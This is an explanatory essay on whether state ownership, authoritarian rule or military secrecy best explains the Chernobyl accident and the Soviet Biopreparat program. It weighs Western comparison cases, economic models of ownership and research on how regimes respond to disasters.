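# Authoritarian rule or state ownership: what caused the Soviet technological disasters?

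## Two Soviet disasters and three explanations

The Chernobyl accident was an explosion and fire at a nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Biopreparat was a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories where, from the early 1970s, the Soviet Union secretly worked on biological weapons it had renounced by treaty. Both arose in a country where the state owned nearly everything, one party ruled without a free press, independent courts or competitive elections, and military secrecy covered much of science and industry. Any of these three conditions could explain what went wrong, and each would have different implications for other countries. If state ownership was the cause, a democracy that nationalizes a dangerous technology, as some people propose for artificial intelligence, should expect similar trouble. If one-party rule was the cause, the warning applies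 mostly to countries without elections or a free press. If military secrecy was the cause, similar trouble could recur in weapons work anywhere.

Writers on the subject disagree. *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster*, an opinion piece that the American libertarian magazine *Reason* published in April 2026, blames communism. *Stages of crisis management*, a United Nations University chapter from around 1993, takes nearly the opposite view, that whether a political system is democratic or totalitarian "probably has little impact on crisis management".

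### The accident at Chernobyl

The station stood about 130 km north of Kiev. Its four reactors were RBMK-1000s, a type the Soviet Union built only on its own territory, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. On the night of the accident, the crew of Unit 4 was running a safety test. If the station lost outside power, its emergency diesel generators needed between 40 seconds and three minutes to restart the cooling pumps, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*. The engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could drive the pumps in the meantime as it slowed down.

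During the preparations the reactor's power fell much too low. To raise it, the operators pulled out almost all the control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, and they went ahead at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. In that state the reactor was dangerous in two ways. When cooling water boiled into steam, the reaction sped up, which boiled more water. The control rods also strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core when they first moved back in, because most of them carried a length of graphite below the absorbing section. When the crew triggered the shutdown, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor.

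Nobody knows for certain what began the surge. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded that the control rods probably contributed decisively. In 1986 Soviet scientists had blamed the operators almost entirely, and the same group had found their account plausible. In 1992 the group still judged some of the crew's decisions harshly, but it put more weight on the reactor's design, including the rod flaw that the designers had known about since 1983.

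The explosion killed two workers, and 28 more people died of acute radiation syndrome within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. Reason notes that officials waited 36 hours before ordering the 45,000 inhabitants of Pripyat, the nearest town, to leave. The Soviet Union announced the accident to the world on 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

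### From air to grass to milk to thyroid

Much of the harm to people who lived farther away came from iodine-131 in milk. Iodine-131 is a radioactive product of fission with a half-life of eight days, which means that half of any amount decays in that time, and all but about a thousandth decays in 80 days. A damaged reactor releases it into the air. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and within days it is in their milk. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, needs iodine to make hormones and takes up the radioactive kind as readily as the ordinary kind. Children drink a lot of milk, and each glass gives them a larger dose than it gives an adult because their thyroids are smaller.

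*Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018), by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation, traces the high thyroid doses of children and adolescents after Chernobyl almost entirely to fresh milk they drank in the first few weeks. Doctors in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most contaminated Russian regions registered nearly 20,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people who had been under 18 in 1986. The committee attributes about a quarter of these cases, or roughly 5,000, to radiation. The uncertainty range is at least 7 to 50 percent, or about 1,400 to 10,000 cases. The rest reflect the group's ageing and more thorough screening with better instruments. Thyroid cancer is usually treatable, and of the cases reported by 2005, fifteen had proved fatal.

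A warning to keep children off fresh milk for some weeks prevents most of the dose from iodine-131 in milk, but only if it comes early, so each day of secrecy can harm their health. The disclosure delay, the time between officials learning of a danger and the people exposed to it hearing of it, therefore matters more with iodine-131 than with a poison that lingers for decades.

Accounts of such releases use two kinds of units. The becquerel and the curie measure how radioactive a quantity of material is. One becquerel is one atomic decay per second, and the curie, an older unit, is 37 billion becquerels, about the activity of a gram of radium. The gray measures the radiation energy a body absorbs, and one gray is one joule per kilogram of tissue. Becquerels can't be converted to grays at a fixed rate because the dose depends on where the material goes. A small release over dairy country may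 expose thousands of children, while a large one that blows out to sea may expose nobody. For Chernobyl, UNSCEAR estimates that the average thyroid dose was about 900 milligray (0.9 gray) among evacuated children and adolescents and about 170 milligray among those who stayed in the contaminated areas.

### Biopreparat

Biopreparat was a different sort of disaster, in which a government secretly built up the means for mass killing in violation of a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took force in 1975. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program only a few months before the signing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its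 Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that a top-secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat in 1971, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* dates its actual founding to 1973. Its cover was that it was a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. This was partly true, because about half the staff worked on cures and antidotes while the other half developed weapons.

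Estimates of the size of the Soviet biological weapons program depend on what is counted. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 facilities for the whole program, which included laboratories under the ministries of defense, agriculture and health as well as Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists gives about 40 for Biopreparat alone, which is hard to reconcile with Leitenberg's figure. Part of the difficulty is that outsiders have learned about the program largely from defectors and former employees on the nominally civilian side, whereas the Ministry of Defense ran the larger part, as Zilinskas pointed out in an earlier article. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992, but whether Russia ever closed all of it remains unknown.

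### Three factors that the Soviet cases cannot separate

State ownership means that the government holds title to a facility or program and pays for it. Ownership doesn't determine who runs the facility or who checks its safety, so it helps to distinguish three roles that different bodies can fill. The owner pays for the facility, the operator runs it from day to day, and the safety judge decides whether it is safe enough to run. At Hanford and Rocky Flats, two American nuclear weapons sites, the government owned the plant and private companies ran it under contract, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated.

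Self-regulation means that the body that runs or promotes a technology also judges its safety. Chernobyl is a clear example. The Ministry of Power operated the station, and the Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery was responsible for the reactor's design. The state committee that approved the station's safety report in 1975 was a division of that second ministry until 1984, according to a Soviet commission's account in an annex to the IAEA volume. Self-regulation also occurs outside the Soviet Union and without state ownership. When construction began at Three Mile Island, a privately owned station in Pennsylvania, the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and Congress separated the two duties only in 1974. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists finds the same conflict of interest in Japan before the Fukushima accident of 2011. Self-regulation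 is therefore a cause of the Chernobyl disaster worth taking seriously, but it is not peculiar to communism.

The second factor is a closed one-party regime, meaning a state with one legal ruling party and no free press, independent courts or competitive elections. The third is military secrecy, the legal classification of information because it bears on weapons or national security, under any form of government. The two are easy to confuse because both suppress information. In 1985, Reason reports, the Soviet power minister, Anatoly Mayorets, declared information about the energy industry's harmful effects on workers, the public and the environment unfit for publication. The order as described did not concern weapons, so it is an example of regime censorship. A British or American official who classifies an accident report because the reactor made plutonium for bombs is practising military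 secrecy, even though the country has a free press. A related factor is weapons lineage, the descent of a civilian technology, its designers and its habits from a weapons program. A civilian plant can inherit habits of secrecy even where no law classifies its work.

State ownership, authoritarian rule and military secrecy occurred together in the Soviet Union, which makes their effects hard to separate. The origins of Biopreparat illustrate the problem. Its chief scientific promoter, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas, who repeats the remark, allows that it may be apocryphal. Even if it is accurate, it fits all three explanations. State ownership could be to blame, because the state was the only patron science had and a biologist who wanted modern laboratories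 had nowhere else to take his proposal. The regime could be to blame, because Party committees approved every important scientific appointment and no parliament or newspaper could object to the plan. Military secrecy could also be to blame, because the program was classified even more highly than the nuclear one and almost nobody who might have argued against it knew that it existed. Another Soviet example would not help separate these explanations, because the same three conditions would be present.

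### Four things that "disaster" can mean

The word "disaster" also needs taking apart, since at least four separate failures hide in it, and they need not have the same cause.

The first failure is running a dangerous design or program. The IAEA advisers concluded that Chernobyl's reactor fell well short of the Soviet Union's own safety standards at the time it was designed, and it lacked the strong containment building that Western practice required. The second is withholding warnings beforehand. A reactor of the same type in Leningrad had an accident in 1975 that engineers would call a precursor, an earlier and smaller failure that reveals the fault behind a later one. The operating staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident. The third is hiding the event afterwards. In its plainest form, this leads to outside detection, in which someone the responsible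 authority does not control discovers the accident, as the Swedes did. The fourth is failing to correct a fault once it is known. After tests at a Lithuanian plant exposed the problem with the rods in 1983, the designers promised changes but made none.

Biopreparat fits the first and third of these best. The weapons program itself was the danger, and Soviet leaders up to Mikhail Gorbachev denied it to foreign governments. The fourth also applies in a way, since Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen Western approaches to Moscow between May 1990 and July 1991, none of which got the program closed.

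The reactor's missing containment and its crew's ignorance of an accident at a sister plant probably had different causes. *Reason* blames the missing containment on planners who would not add 25 to 30 percent to the cost of each plant, while the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* points to the reactor's colossal size. Both may be right, because a bigger reactor needs a more expensive building. Either way, it was a decision about money and engineering, of a kind that a private company under pressure could also make. Keeping the crew ignorant did not reduce construction costs, and to explain it one has to look at who controlled information and why.

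Once the outcomes are separated, the two sides disagree less directly than their headlines suggest. Reason mostly explains why the reactor was dangerous and why its operators had no warning. It names two deeper causes, central planning and totalitarian secrecy. In the terms used here, central planning is mainly a matter of state ownership and secrecy mainly a matter of the regime. "Communism" covers both, so the word doesn't help distinguish between them.

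The United Nations University chapter is about what happens after an accident. It compares the Soviet authorities with British officials at Windscale, where a reactor caught fire in 1957, and with the private company that ran Three Mile Island, and finds that all of them played down the danger and held back information. On this view, ownership matters because victims can sue a company far more easily than a government. This is a weaker case for ownership than it first appears, because by the chapter's own account the private company was no franker than the governments at the start. Ownership changed only what people could do about it later. Suing also requires independent courts, which a closed one-party regime does not have, so the political system still matters. The chapter also compares the kind of response, denial followed by reassurance, but hardly considers how long it lasted. It would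 count two days of silence and thirty years of it as the same pattern, although the first two weeks matter most for a child drinking contaminated milk.

### The cases, and what comparing them can show

To separate the three factors one needs cases in which they do not all occur together.

| Case | Owner | Operator | Regime | Military status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | Ministry of Power | Closed one-party | Civilian, with a weapons lineage |
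| Biopreparat | Soviet state | State network | Closed one-party | Weapons program under civilian cover |
| Windscale, 1957 | British state | UK Atomic Energy Authority | Democracy | Plutonium for weapons |
| Hanford | US government | Private contractors | Democracy | Plutonium for weapons |
| Rocky Flats | US government | Private contractors | Democracy | Parts for nuclear weapons |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private utilities | Metropolitan Edison, a private company | Democracy | Civilian |
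| US biological weapons program, to 1969 | US government | Mainly the US Army | Democracy | Weapons program |
| Reform-era China | Mixed state and private | Varies | Closed one-party | Mainly civilian |

The United States and the Soviet Union both owned and classified their biological weapons programs, but the United States was a democracy and the Soviet Union was a closed one-party regime. Washington announced the end of its offensive program in November 1969, while Moscow approved a major expansion of its own about two years later. Because both programs were state-owned and secret, neither factor alone can explain the difference, so the type of regime is the likelier explanation.

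The comparison can only make an explanation more likely, because two countries never differ in only one respect. Zilinskas describes Soviet generals who believed the United States was ahead in strategic arms, an armed border conflict with China in 1969, and biologists who had fallen far behind the West after Stalin and Khrushchev suppressed genetics. A democracy in that position might also have wanted new weapons, though it is harder to say whether it could have kept them secret for twenty years.

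There are also very few cases. Three factors, each present or absent, make eight combinations. The table clearly covers four of them, and China, with its mixed ownership, partly covers a fifth. One missing combination is a state-owned civilian plant in a democracy, with no link to weapons. Every state-owned facility in the democratic rows made weapons or their ingredients, so those rows alone cannot separate the effect of state ownership from that of military secrecy.

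These cases are also not a random sample. They are famous because something went wrong and somebody found out. The table leaves out any concealment that succeeded completely, as well as the many plants, public and private, that ran for decades without a serious accident. Eight cases are enough to refute the claim that only closed regimes hide their failures, since that takes a single counterexample, but they cannot establish how often each kind of owner or regime does so. Most of the documents behind the American decision of 1969 are open to the public, while those of the Soviet program remain classified. A democracy's concealments are therefore easier to find years later, and a simple count of known cover-ups will tend to understate the closed regime's share.

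## Why state ownership might make technology more dangerous, or safer

One argument against state ownership is that a government has less to lose than a private company if its plant is unsafe. A private company can lose money, lawsuits and its licence, and can eventually go out of business. A government can't go bankrupt, is hard to punish, and employs the inspectors who check its plants. These differences are real, but they may not all make a plant more dangerous.

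### Bankruptcy, lawsuits and friendly inspectors

A firm that loses money for long enough normally has to close. The Hungarian economist János Kornai said that a firm has a "soft budget constraint" when it can count on someone else, usually the state, to cover its losses. Its managers then have less reason to fear an expensive mistake. Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that officials prefer to keep a failing state company running and gamble on its recovery, because selling it would mean admitting their own failure. Guriev is writing about financial losses, but officials who won't admit that a factory is losing money may be just as slow to admit that a reactor is dangerous.

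On the other hand, a soft budget removes one motive for cutting corners. A company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose from an accident, whereas a state that covers any loss could also pay for a containment building. But state backing keeps a plant open without necessarily giving its managers money for safety. The political scientists Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, point out that public managers need political support for every price increase and every large investment, so meeting a safety rule can be harder for them than for a private firm. The Soviet state could not go bankrupt, yet according to *Reason*, its planners left out the containment at Chernobyl to save money.

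The claim that governments are hard to punish has some support in American law. Konisky and Teodoro cite earlier research showing that regulators may face legal limits on the penalties they can impose on public agencies, and that courts impose lower civil penalties on government-owned violators. The public also pays for a fine that was supposed to protect it. Regulators can rarely make a realistic threat to close a public agency; the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could hardly shut down the US Navy.

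For nuclear power, though, private owners have some of the same protection. According to the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, the Price-Anderson Act has to a large extent freed individual reactor operators from liability for accident damage beyond the plant. A private owner can still lose the reactor and its income, which is a strong reason to avoid an accident. But people downwind can't rely on the threat of a ruinous lawsuit to keep the operator careful.

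The classic pessimists about inspection are James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, who asked in 1977 whether the government can regulate itself. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Konisky and Teodoro, that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". The usual example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite environmental laws. It lost before regulators and in court, then obtained an exemption from Congress. A private company can lobby too, but a public agency usually has more allies in the legislature and can argue that it already serves the public.

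The Tellico case also shows what can restrain a state owner. Another part of the government ruled against the Authority, which then had to win an exemption from an elected legislature. Robert Durant, who studied the same agency's resistance to clean air and water laws, came away optimistic that government can regulate itself. How well it can do so depends largely on whether the inspector is really separate from the owner. The American nuclear weapons complex had no such separate inspector for most of its history.

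### What a contract leaves out

An equally serious argument on the other side is that private owners will cut whatever a contract doesn't protect. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this argument with prisons in mind. It assumes that no contract can describe everything that might happen in a prison, so whoever controls the building decides what to do in cases the contract doesn't cover. It also treats regulation as a kind of incomplete contract, so the argument extends to a private reactor whose owner has to follow safety rules.

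In the model a manager can put effort into two things, cutting costs (*e*) and improving quality (*i*). For a dangerous technology, quality can be read as safety. The benefit to society *B* and the running cost *C* are then

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ describe the basic service that the contract specifies. Cost cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort on improvement raises quality by β(i), net of the improvement's cost. The two kinds of effort cost the manager e + i. Both sides can see the changes in quality but can't prove them to a court, so no contract can include rewards or penalties for them.

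The best outcome for society is to put effort into each activity until one more unit of it brings in exactly one unit of benefit. Writing b′, c′ and β′ for the effect of a little more effort, this means

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and the government bears the whole loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, however, the owner has to negotiate with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally. The owner therefore chooses

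c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

Because the damage b drops out of the first condition, the model predicts that private owners will cut safety too much wherever the contract can't specify it. They also improve safety too little, because they keep only half the gain.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government takes the lost quality into account before it agrees to a cut, but the manager's reward is smaller. Once an idea is out, the government can replace the manager and still use part of it. The model calls the part that depends on the original manager λ, a number between 0 and 1, and the public manager chooses

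(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

Under public ownership there is too little cost cutting and too little improvement.

Suppose, for example, that cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) = 4√e million dollars and does b(e) = e million dollars of damage, and that λ is one half.

| | Best for society | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cost cutting | 1 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Money saved | 4 | 8 | 1.6 |
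| Safety lost | 1 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Net gain to society | 2 | 0 | 1.28 |

The private owner saves five times as much as the public manager, but the lost safety and the cost of the effort cancel out the whole saving. If managers could only cut costs, society would be better off with the public plant. If they can also improve safety, with β(i) = 6√i, the private owner's improvements are worth 6.75 million after the cost of the effort, and the public manager's are worth 3.94 million. The totals become 6.75 million for the private plant and 5.22 million for the public one, so society is now better off with the private plant.

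Under the model, state ownership is therefore better only where cost cutting does a lot of hidden damage and innovation matters little, or where public managers have nearly as much reason to innovate as private ones. Hart and colleagues thought prisons fitted this description. In a Tennessee comparison, a private prison reported 214 injuries to inmates and staff over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's evaluators gave the gap less weight because the prisons may have reported injuries differently. The same doubt applies to most accident statistics, since a plant with more recorded incidents may just be reporting them more honestly.

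They reached the opposite conclusion about weapons procurement. They favored private suppliers because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters a great deal. But a performance test on a finished weapon doesn't detect waste that leaked from the factory. Their model also treats a company with the right to run a government-owned facility much like an owner, because the company controls daily operations. By that reasoning, the contractor-operated weapons plants at Hanford and Rocky Flats count partly as private.

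Two assumptions make the model hard to apply to Chernobyl. First, Hart and colleagues rule out cost cuts whose damage outweighs the savings, which are the most worrying cuts at a reactor. Leaving them out probably makes the private owner look better than it should. Second, the basic model favors the state by assuming that the official who must approve the cuts cares about exactly what society cares about. At Chernobyl, if *Reason* is right about the containment, the planners who represented the owner made the cut themselves, so nobody above the plant manager was there to object on the public's behalf.

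### Polluters and water suppliers

The best measurements of ownership and rule-breaking come from American air and water pollution law, under which one federal agency oversees public and private plants that do much the same work. Konisky and Teodoro compared 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities. They controlled for the state, the year, past violations, the facility's size or type, and the surrounding county's income and ethnic makeup.

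| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in any way | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
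| Fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

These percentages make the differences look larger than they are. Only about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke air rules in an average year, and about 5 percent had serious violations, so the gap is roughly one percentage point in each case. For water, public ownership added about 0.02 health violations a year and 0.18 testing and reporting violations. The second difference is more interesting here because those violations include failing to tell customers about their water quality. It suggests that public operators may be somewhat worse at disclosure, even in a democracy.

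The result is less solid for other industries. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other large source of air pollution to their sample, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also cite a 2008 study in which Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec found little difference between public and private water systems, but attribute much of the disagreement to method. The true gap would be larger than the recorded one if regulators go easier on public agencies and so record fewer of their violations, as they may.

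The reasons for the gap are also open to dispute. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, suggest that forces beyond managers' control affect violations at publicly owned sewage works, and that motives other than money may make managers respond more strongly to regulators. Konisky said of privatization that "it's not the only solution", according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), which mentions stronger incentives and more help for public agencies as alternatives.

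None of these facilities could have caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. A utility that skips a water sample is not much like a ministry that runs a reactor with a known fault, and a gap of one percentage point is far too small to explain the Soviet record. Fatal accidents in China's coal mines, which have had both state and private owners, are a closer comparison to the Soviet disasters.

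### American reactors before and after a sale

There is evidence from nuclear power itself, but it compares two kinds of private owner. According to Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, regulated utilities ran the US nuclear industry for its first four decades. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and the utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies whose income depended on market prices.

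*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry. If anything, safety improved at the sold reactors. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation exposure among workers, though the estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

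Hausman's explanation is relevant to the soft budget constraint. The old utilities could generally recover their costs through regulated prices, so they lost less from an outage. The new owners lost large profits every day a reactor stood idle, which gave them a reason to prevent the problems that lead to long shutdowns. Hausman says this incentive only works if a strict regulator can order a shutdown. She also warns that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs, and that no one can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

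The improvement may be smaller than she found. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems with the data and methods in research on unplanned emergency shutdowns, and finds a much weaker effect, which is not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. The evidence supports only the modest conclusion that harder budgets did not visibly make American reactors less safe. It doesn't show how safely a state owner would have run them.

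The regulator may matter more than whether the owner is public or private. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) reports that American reactors with longer licensing reviews had fewer reportable safety events. This is a correlation, and newer reactors may have differed in other ways, but it fits Hausman's view that the profit motive needs a strong regulator.

### A Soviet reactor in Finland

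The Loviisa plant in Finland is a more direct test, because a democracy's state-owned power company, Imatran Voima (later part of Fortum), bought the plant's reactors from the Soviet Union. The two units joined the grid in 1977 and 1980, according to STUK, the Finnish radiation and nuclear safety authority.

According to Fortum, the reactors, turbines and generators were Soviet, while the safety and control systems came from the West. The Finns also added a steel containment with ice condensers, which hold large stores of ice that cool escaping steam and so limit the pressure inside. Fortum describes this gas-tight containment as the third barrier against a release, after the fuel's metal cladding and the reactor vessel. Shift supervisors and operators need a personal licence from STUK for the particular unit they run.

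A state owner was therefore willing to pay for the kind of protection that Chernobyl lacked, and a regulator from the same state was able to supervise that owner. By the time of STUK's *Finnish 9th national report* (2022), both Loviisa units had been in service for more than forty years. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland* puts their output at 18 percent above the original capacity. Loviisa also adds a case missing from the main comparison, a state-owned civilian plant in a democracy that had no nuclear weapons program.

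Loviisa is only one plant, however, and most plants never have a serious accident, whoever owns them. Its pressurised water reactors lack the RBMK's combination of graphite and boiling water, so they might have been safer than Chernobyl's even under Soviet management. The containment is better evidence than the clean record, because building it was a deliberate and expensive choice. But we can't tell from Loviisa whether elections, a free press, the regulator or Finnish caution about Soviet equipment contributed most to that choice.

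### France and the cloud

France has a much larger state-owned industry, and Électricité de France (EDF) runs all the country's power reactors. *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) analyzes more than 19,000 safety events that EDF reported between 1997 and 2015. That many reports show that a state-owned operator can report its problems routinely, but they don't show how many it missed. The researchers restricted their analysis to types of event that managers reliably detect and declare.

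French officials handled the fallout from Chernobyl much less well. *La contamination de l'air*, from IRSN, the country's former radiation safety institute, shows that air contamination peaked on 1 May 1986 in the northeast and lasted until 5 May in the southeast. On 6 May the Ministry of Agriculture announced that distance had left France "totally spared" by the fallout (quoted in French in Belbéoch and Belbéoch, 1993, *Tchernobyl une catastrophe*). The air was about a hundred times cleaner by then, but iodine-131 that had settled on pasture on 1 May still had about two-thirds of its radioactivity.

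The official radiation service, the SCPRI, also reassured the public. According to *Lettre à la rédaction*, a letter to a journal, it maintained that fallout had not reached a dangerous level anywhere in France, and the government took none of the health precautions that neighboring countries did. Schmitt, who defends the service in *Le nuage de Tchernobyl*, says that it gave out regular information from 29 April, and that the ministry's next sentence did mention increases in radioactivity. He calls the ministry's first sentence stupid, but objects that critics blamed it on Pierre Pellerin, the head of the radiation service, who hadn't written it.

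The service had measured the fallout. ASNR (2025), the present French nuclear safety authority, based its new dose estimates heavily on measurements in air, soil and food by its predecessors, including the SCPRI. Officials failed mainly in what they told people. State ownership may have contributed, because a government that owned the reactors had an interest in keeping public confidence in them. But France hadn't caused this accident, and EDF wasn't the body informing the public. The episode is therefore evidence about a government with a stake in nuclear power, and only indirectly about how a state-owned operator would report its own disaster.

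French people who doubted the official account could investigate and challenge it, whereas Soviet citizens in 1986 had no independent laboratory to consult. Yves Michel's *Contaminations radioactives* (2021) recounts that critics founded CRIIRAD, an independent group that investigates radioactivity, in May 1986 in response to what they saw as official misinformation. In 2001 CRIIRAD, about 500 thyroid patients and their national association accused Pellerin of understating the risks. SFRP's *Mon Tchernobyl à moi* (2021), a sympathetic account by a former colleague, says that he came under formal investigation in 2006 and was cleared in 2012. The court's decision counts against the charge that he broke the law, but it doesn't show that the ministry's statement was true.

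## Why a closed regime might hide failures and repeat them

Soviet citizens couldn't vote their leaders out or check their government's claims as the French critics did. The argument that the regime was to blame has three parts. Rulers who face no election lose little when the public comes to harm, so they do little to prevent it. Without a free press, bad news doesn't reach leaders, even when they would want to act on it. And without independent courts or a legal opposition, nobody outside the government can make it repair a fault it already knows about. All three parts are plausible, but there are good objections to each.

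### What an unelected ruler has to lose

The first step draws on selectorate theory, which starts from the size of a leader's winning coalition, the people he or she has to please to stay in office. A dictator may need only some generals and party officials, and can keep them loyal with money and good jobs. An elected leader needs millions of voters and can't buy each one's support, so it is cheaper to spend on things that benefit everyone, such as flood defenses. If the theory is right, a leader with a small coalition can let ordinary people die without much political risk.

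Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, tested this on 1,111 national leaders between 1961 and 2004. They scored each leader's coalition from 0 for the most autocratic systems to 1 for democracies, and controlled for the leader's age and for the country's income, growth and population. They also looked at anti-government protests, using 4,918 country-years (a country-year is one country in one year). Converted into percentages, their main estimates are roughly these:

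| | Narrowest coalition | Broadest coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' risk of losing office, after one more disaster | 4% higher | 1% lower |
| Leaders' risk of losing office, with ten times as many disaster deaths | No reliable change | 18% higher |
| Protests, after one more disaster | 2% more | No reliable change |
| Protests, with ten times as many disaster deaths | No reliable change | 3% more |

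Elected leaders get into trouble when a disaster kills many people, while autocrats get into trouble when one happens at all, and the number of deaths makes little difference. Quiroz Flores and Smith explain that people under a dictatorship may have plenty of reasons to protest but can't easily or safely get together. A disaster can bring angry survivors together in camps and leave the government less able to suppress them. A ruler who fears such protests has a reason to hide a disaster, but much less reason to prevent deaths. The effects on protest are small, however, and the effect of deaths in democracies disappeared when the researchers used statistical methods designed for counts.

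Disasters can threaten autocrats too. In *Climate Impacts, Political Institutions, and Leader Survival*, Smirnov, Steinwand and colleagues used weather records from 1950 to 2010 instead of casualty figures. They found that floods made leaders more likely to lose office by regular means, such as elections or term limits, and that democracies withstood the pressure better than other regimes. Floods had no significant effect on coups and revolutions. One possible reason is that a ruling party can replace its leader under its own rules before anyone revolts. A dictator who does fall to a coup or revolution risks more than losing office. Earlier research cited in the paper found that 80 percent of leaders removed by irregular means suffer some punishment, from exile to execution.

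Autocrats also protect the public when doing so protects their own supporters. Quiroz Flores (2015) counted the sea-level monitoring stations that countries had installed, as a minimum sign of protection against ocean disasters. Leaders with broad coalitions had installed more. But where the capital was near the coast, which exposed the ruling coalition, leaders under every political system installed more. This objection applies only weakly to Soviet reactors. The Soviet Union operated the same type of reactor as Chernobyl's near Leningrad, its second city. Having important people nearby evidently didn't guarantee a safer design, perhaps because those people didn't know about the danger.

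The first step also doesn't distinguish between two things a ruler might fear, the harm itself and the public hearing about it. Guriev and Treisman argue in *How Modern Dictators Survive* that dictators stay in power less by force or ideology than by convincing people that they are competent. Citizens can't observe competence directly, so they judge it from their living standards, state propaganda and what better-informed people say in any independent media. If they decide that the dictator is incompetent, they may revolt. On this view, admitting a disaster is very dangerous for a dictator, who can spend money on censorship and propaganda to keep people from deciding he is incompetent. A closed regime may therefore have little motive to prevent a disaster but a strong motive to hide it.

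Elections don't always give leaders a good reason to prevent disasters either. Voters reward politicians who manage relief well and pay compensation quickly. The political scientists Healy and Malhotra, whose work Smirnov and colleagues discuss, concluded that democratic governments therefore prepare less for disasters, because prevention earns them less credit. Smirnov and colleagues think the pressure to prepare is stronger, since voters also punish high death tolls. Both pressures could act on the same government, which might neglect a sea wall that nobody notices and still work hard to rescue people after a flood.

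### How bad news gets lost

The best-known argument about the press comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that democracies with a free press don't have major famines, even when they are poor. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that ignores the reports can expect to lose the next election. The press also tells the government things that its own officials won't. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and no independent newspaper could contradict them.

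Comparing states within India avoids many of the differences between whole countries, such as India and China. Indian states all hold elections, but they differ in how many people read newspapers and how competitive their politics are. When harvests fell or floods damaged crops, state governments distributed more food and spent more on relief where newspaper circulation was higher and politicians were more accountable to voters. States with more newspaper readers probably differ in other ways too, so circulation may not explain all of the difference in relief.

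Newspapers are much better at reporting some dangers than others. Sen pointed out that India's free press did far less about everyday undernourishment than about famine, because chronic hunger isn't news. Smirnov and colleagues similarly point out that people may not notice a slow disaster for years, and by then the politicians responsible may have left office. Radioactive contamination can also go unnoticed, even after a sudden accident, since a reporter can't see iodine-131 on grass. A free press can report on it only if someone outside the government has instruments or someone inside is willing to talk. The French critics' laboratory opened too late to warn anyone about the milk of the first few days.

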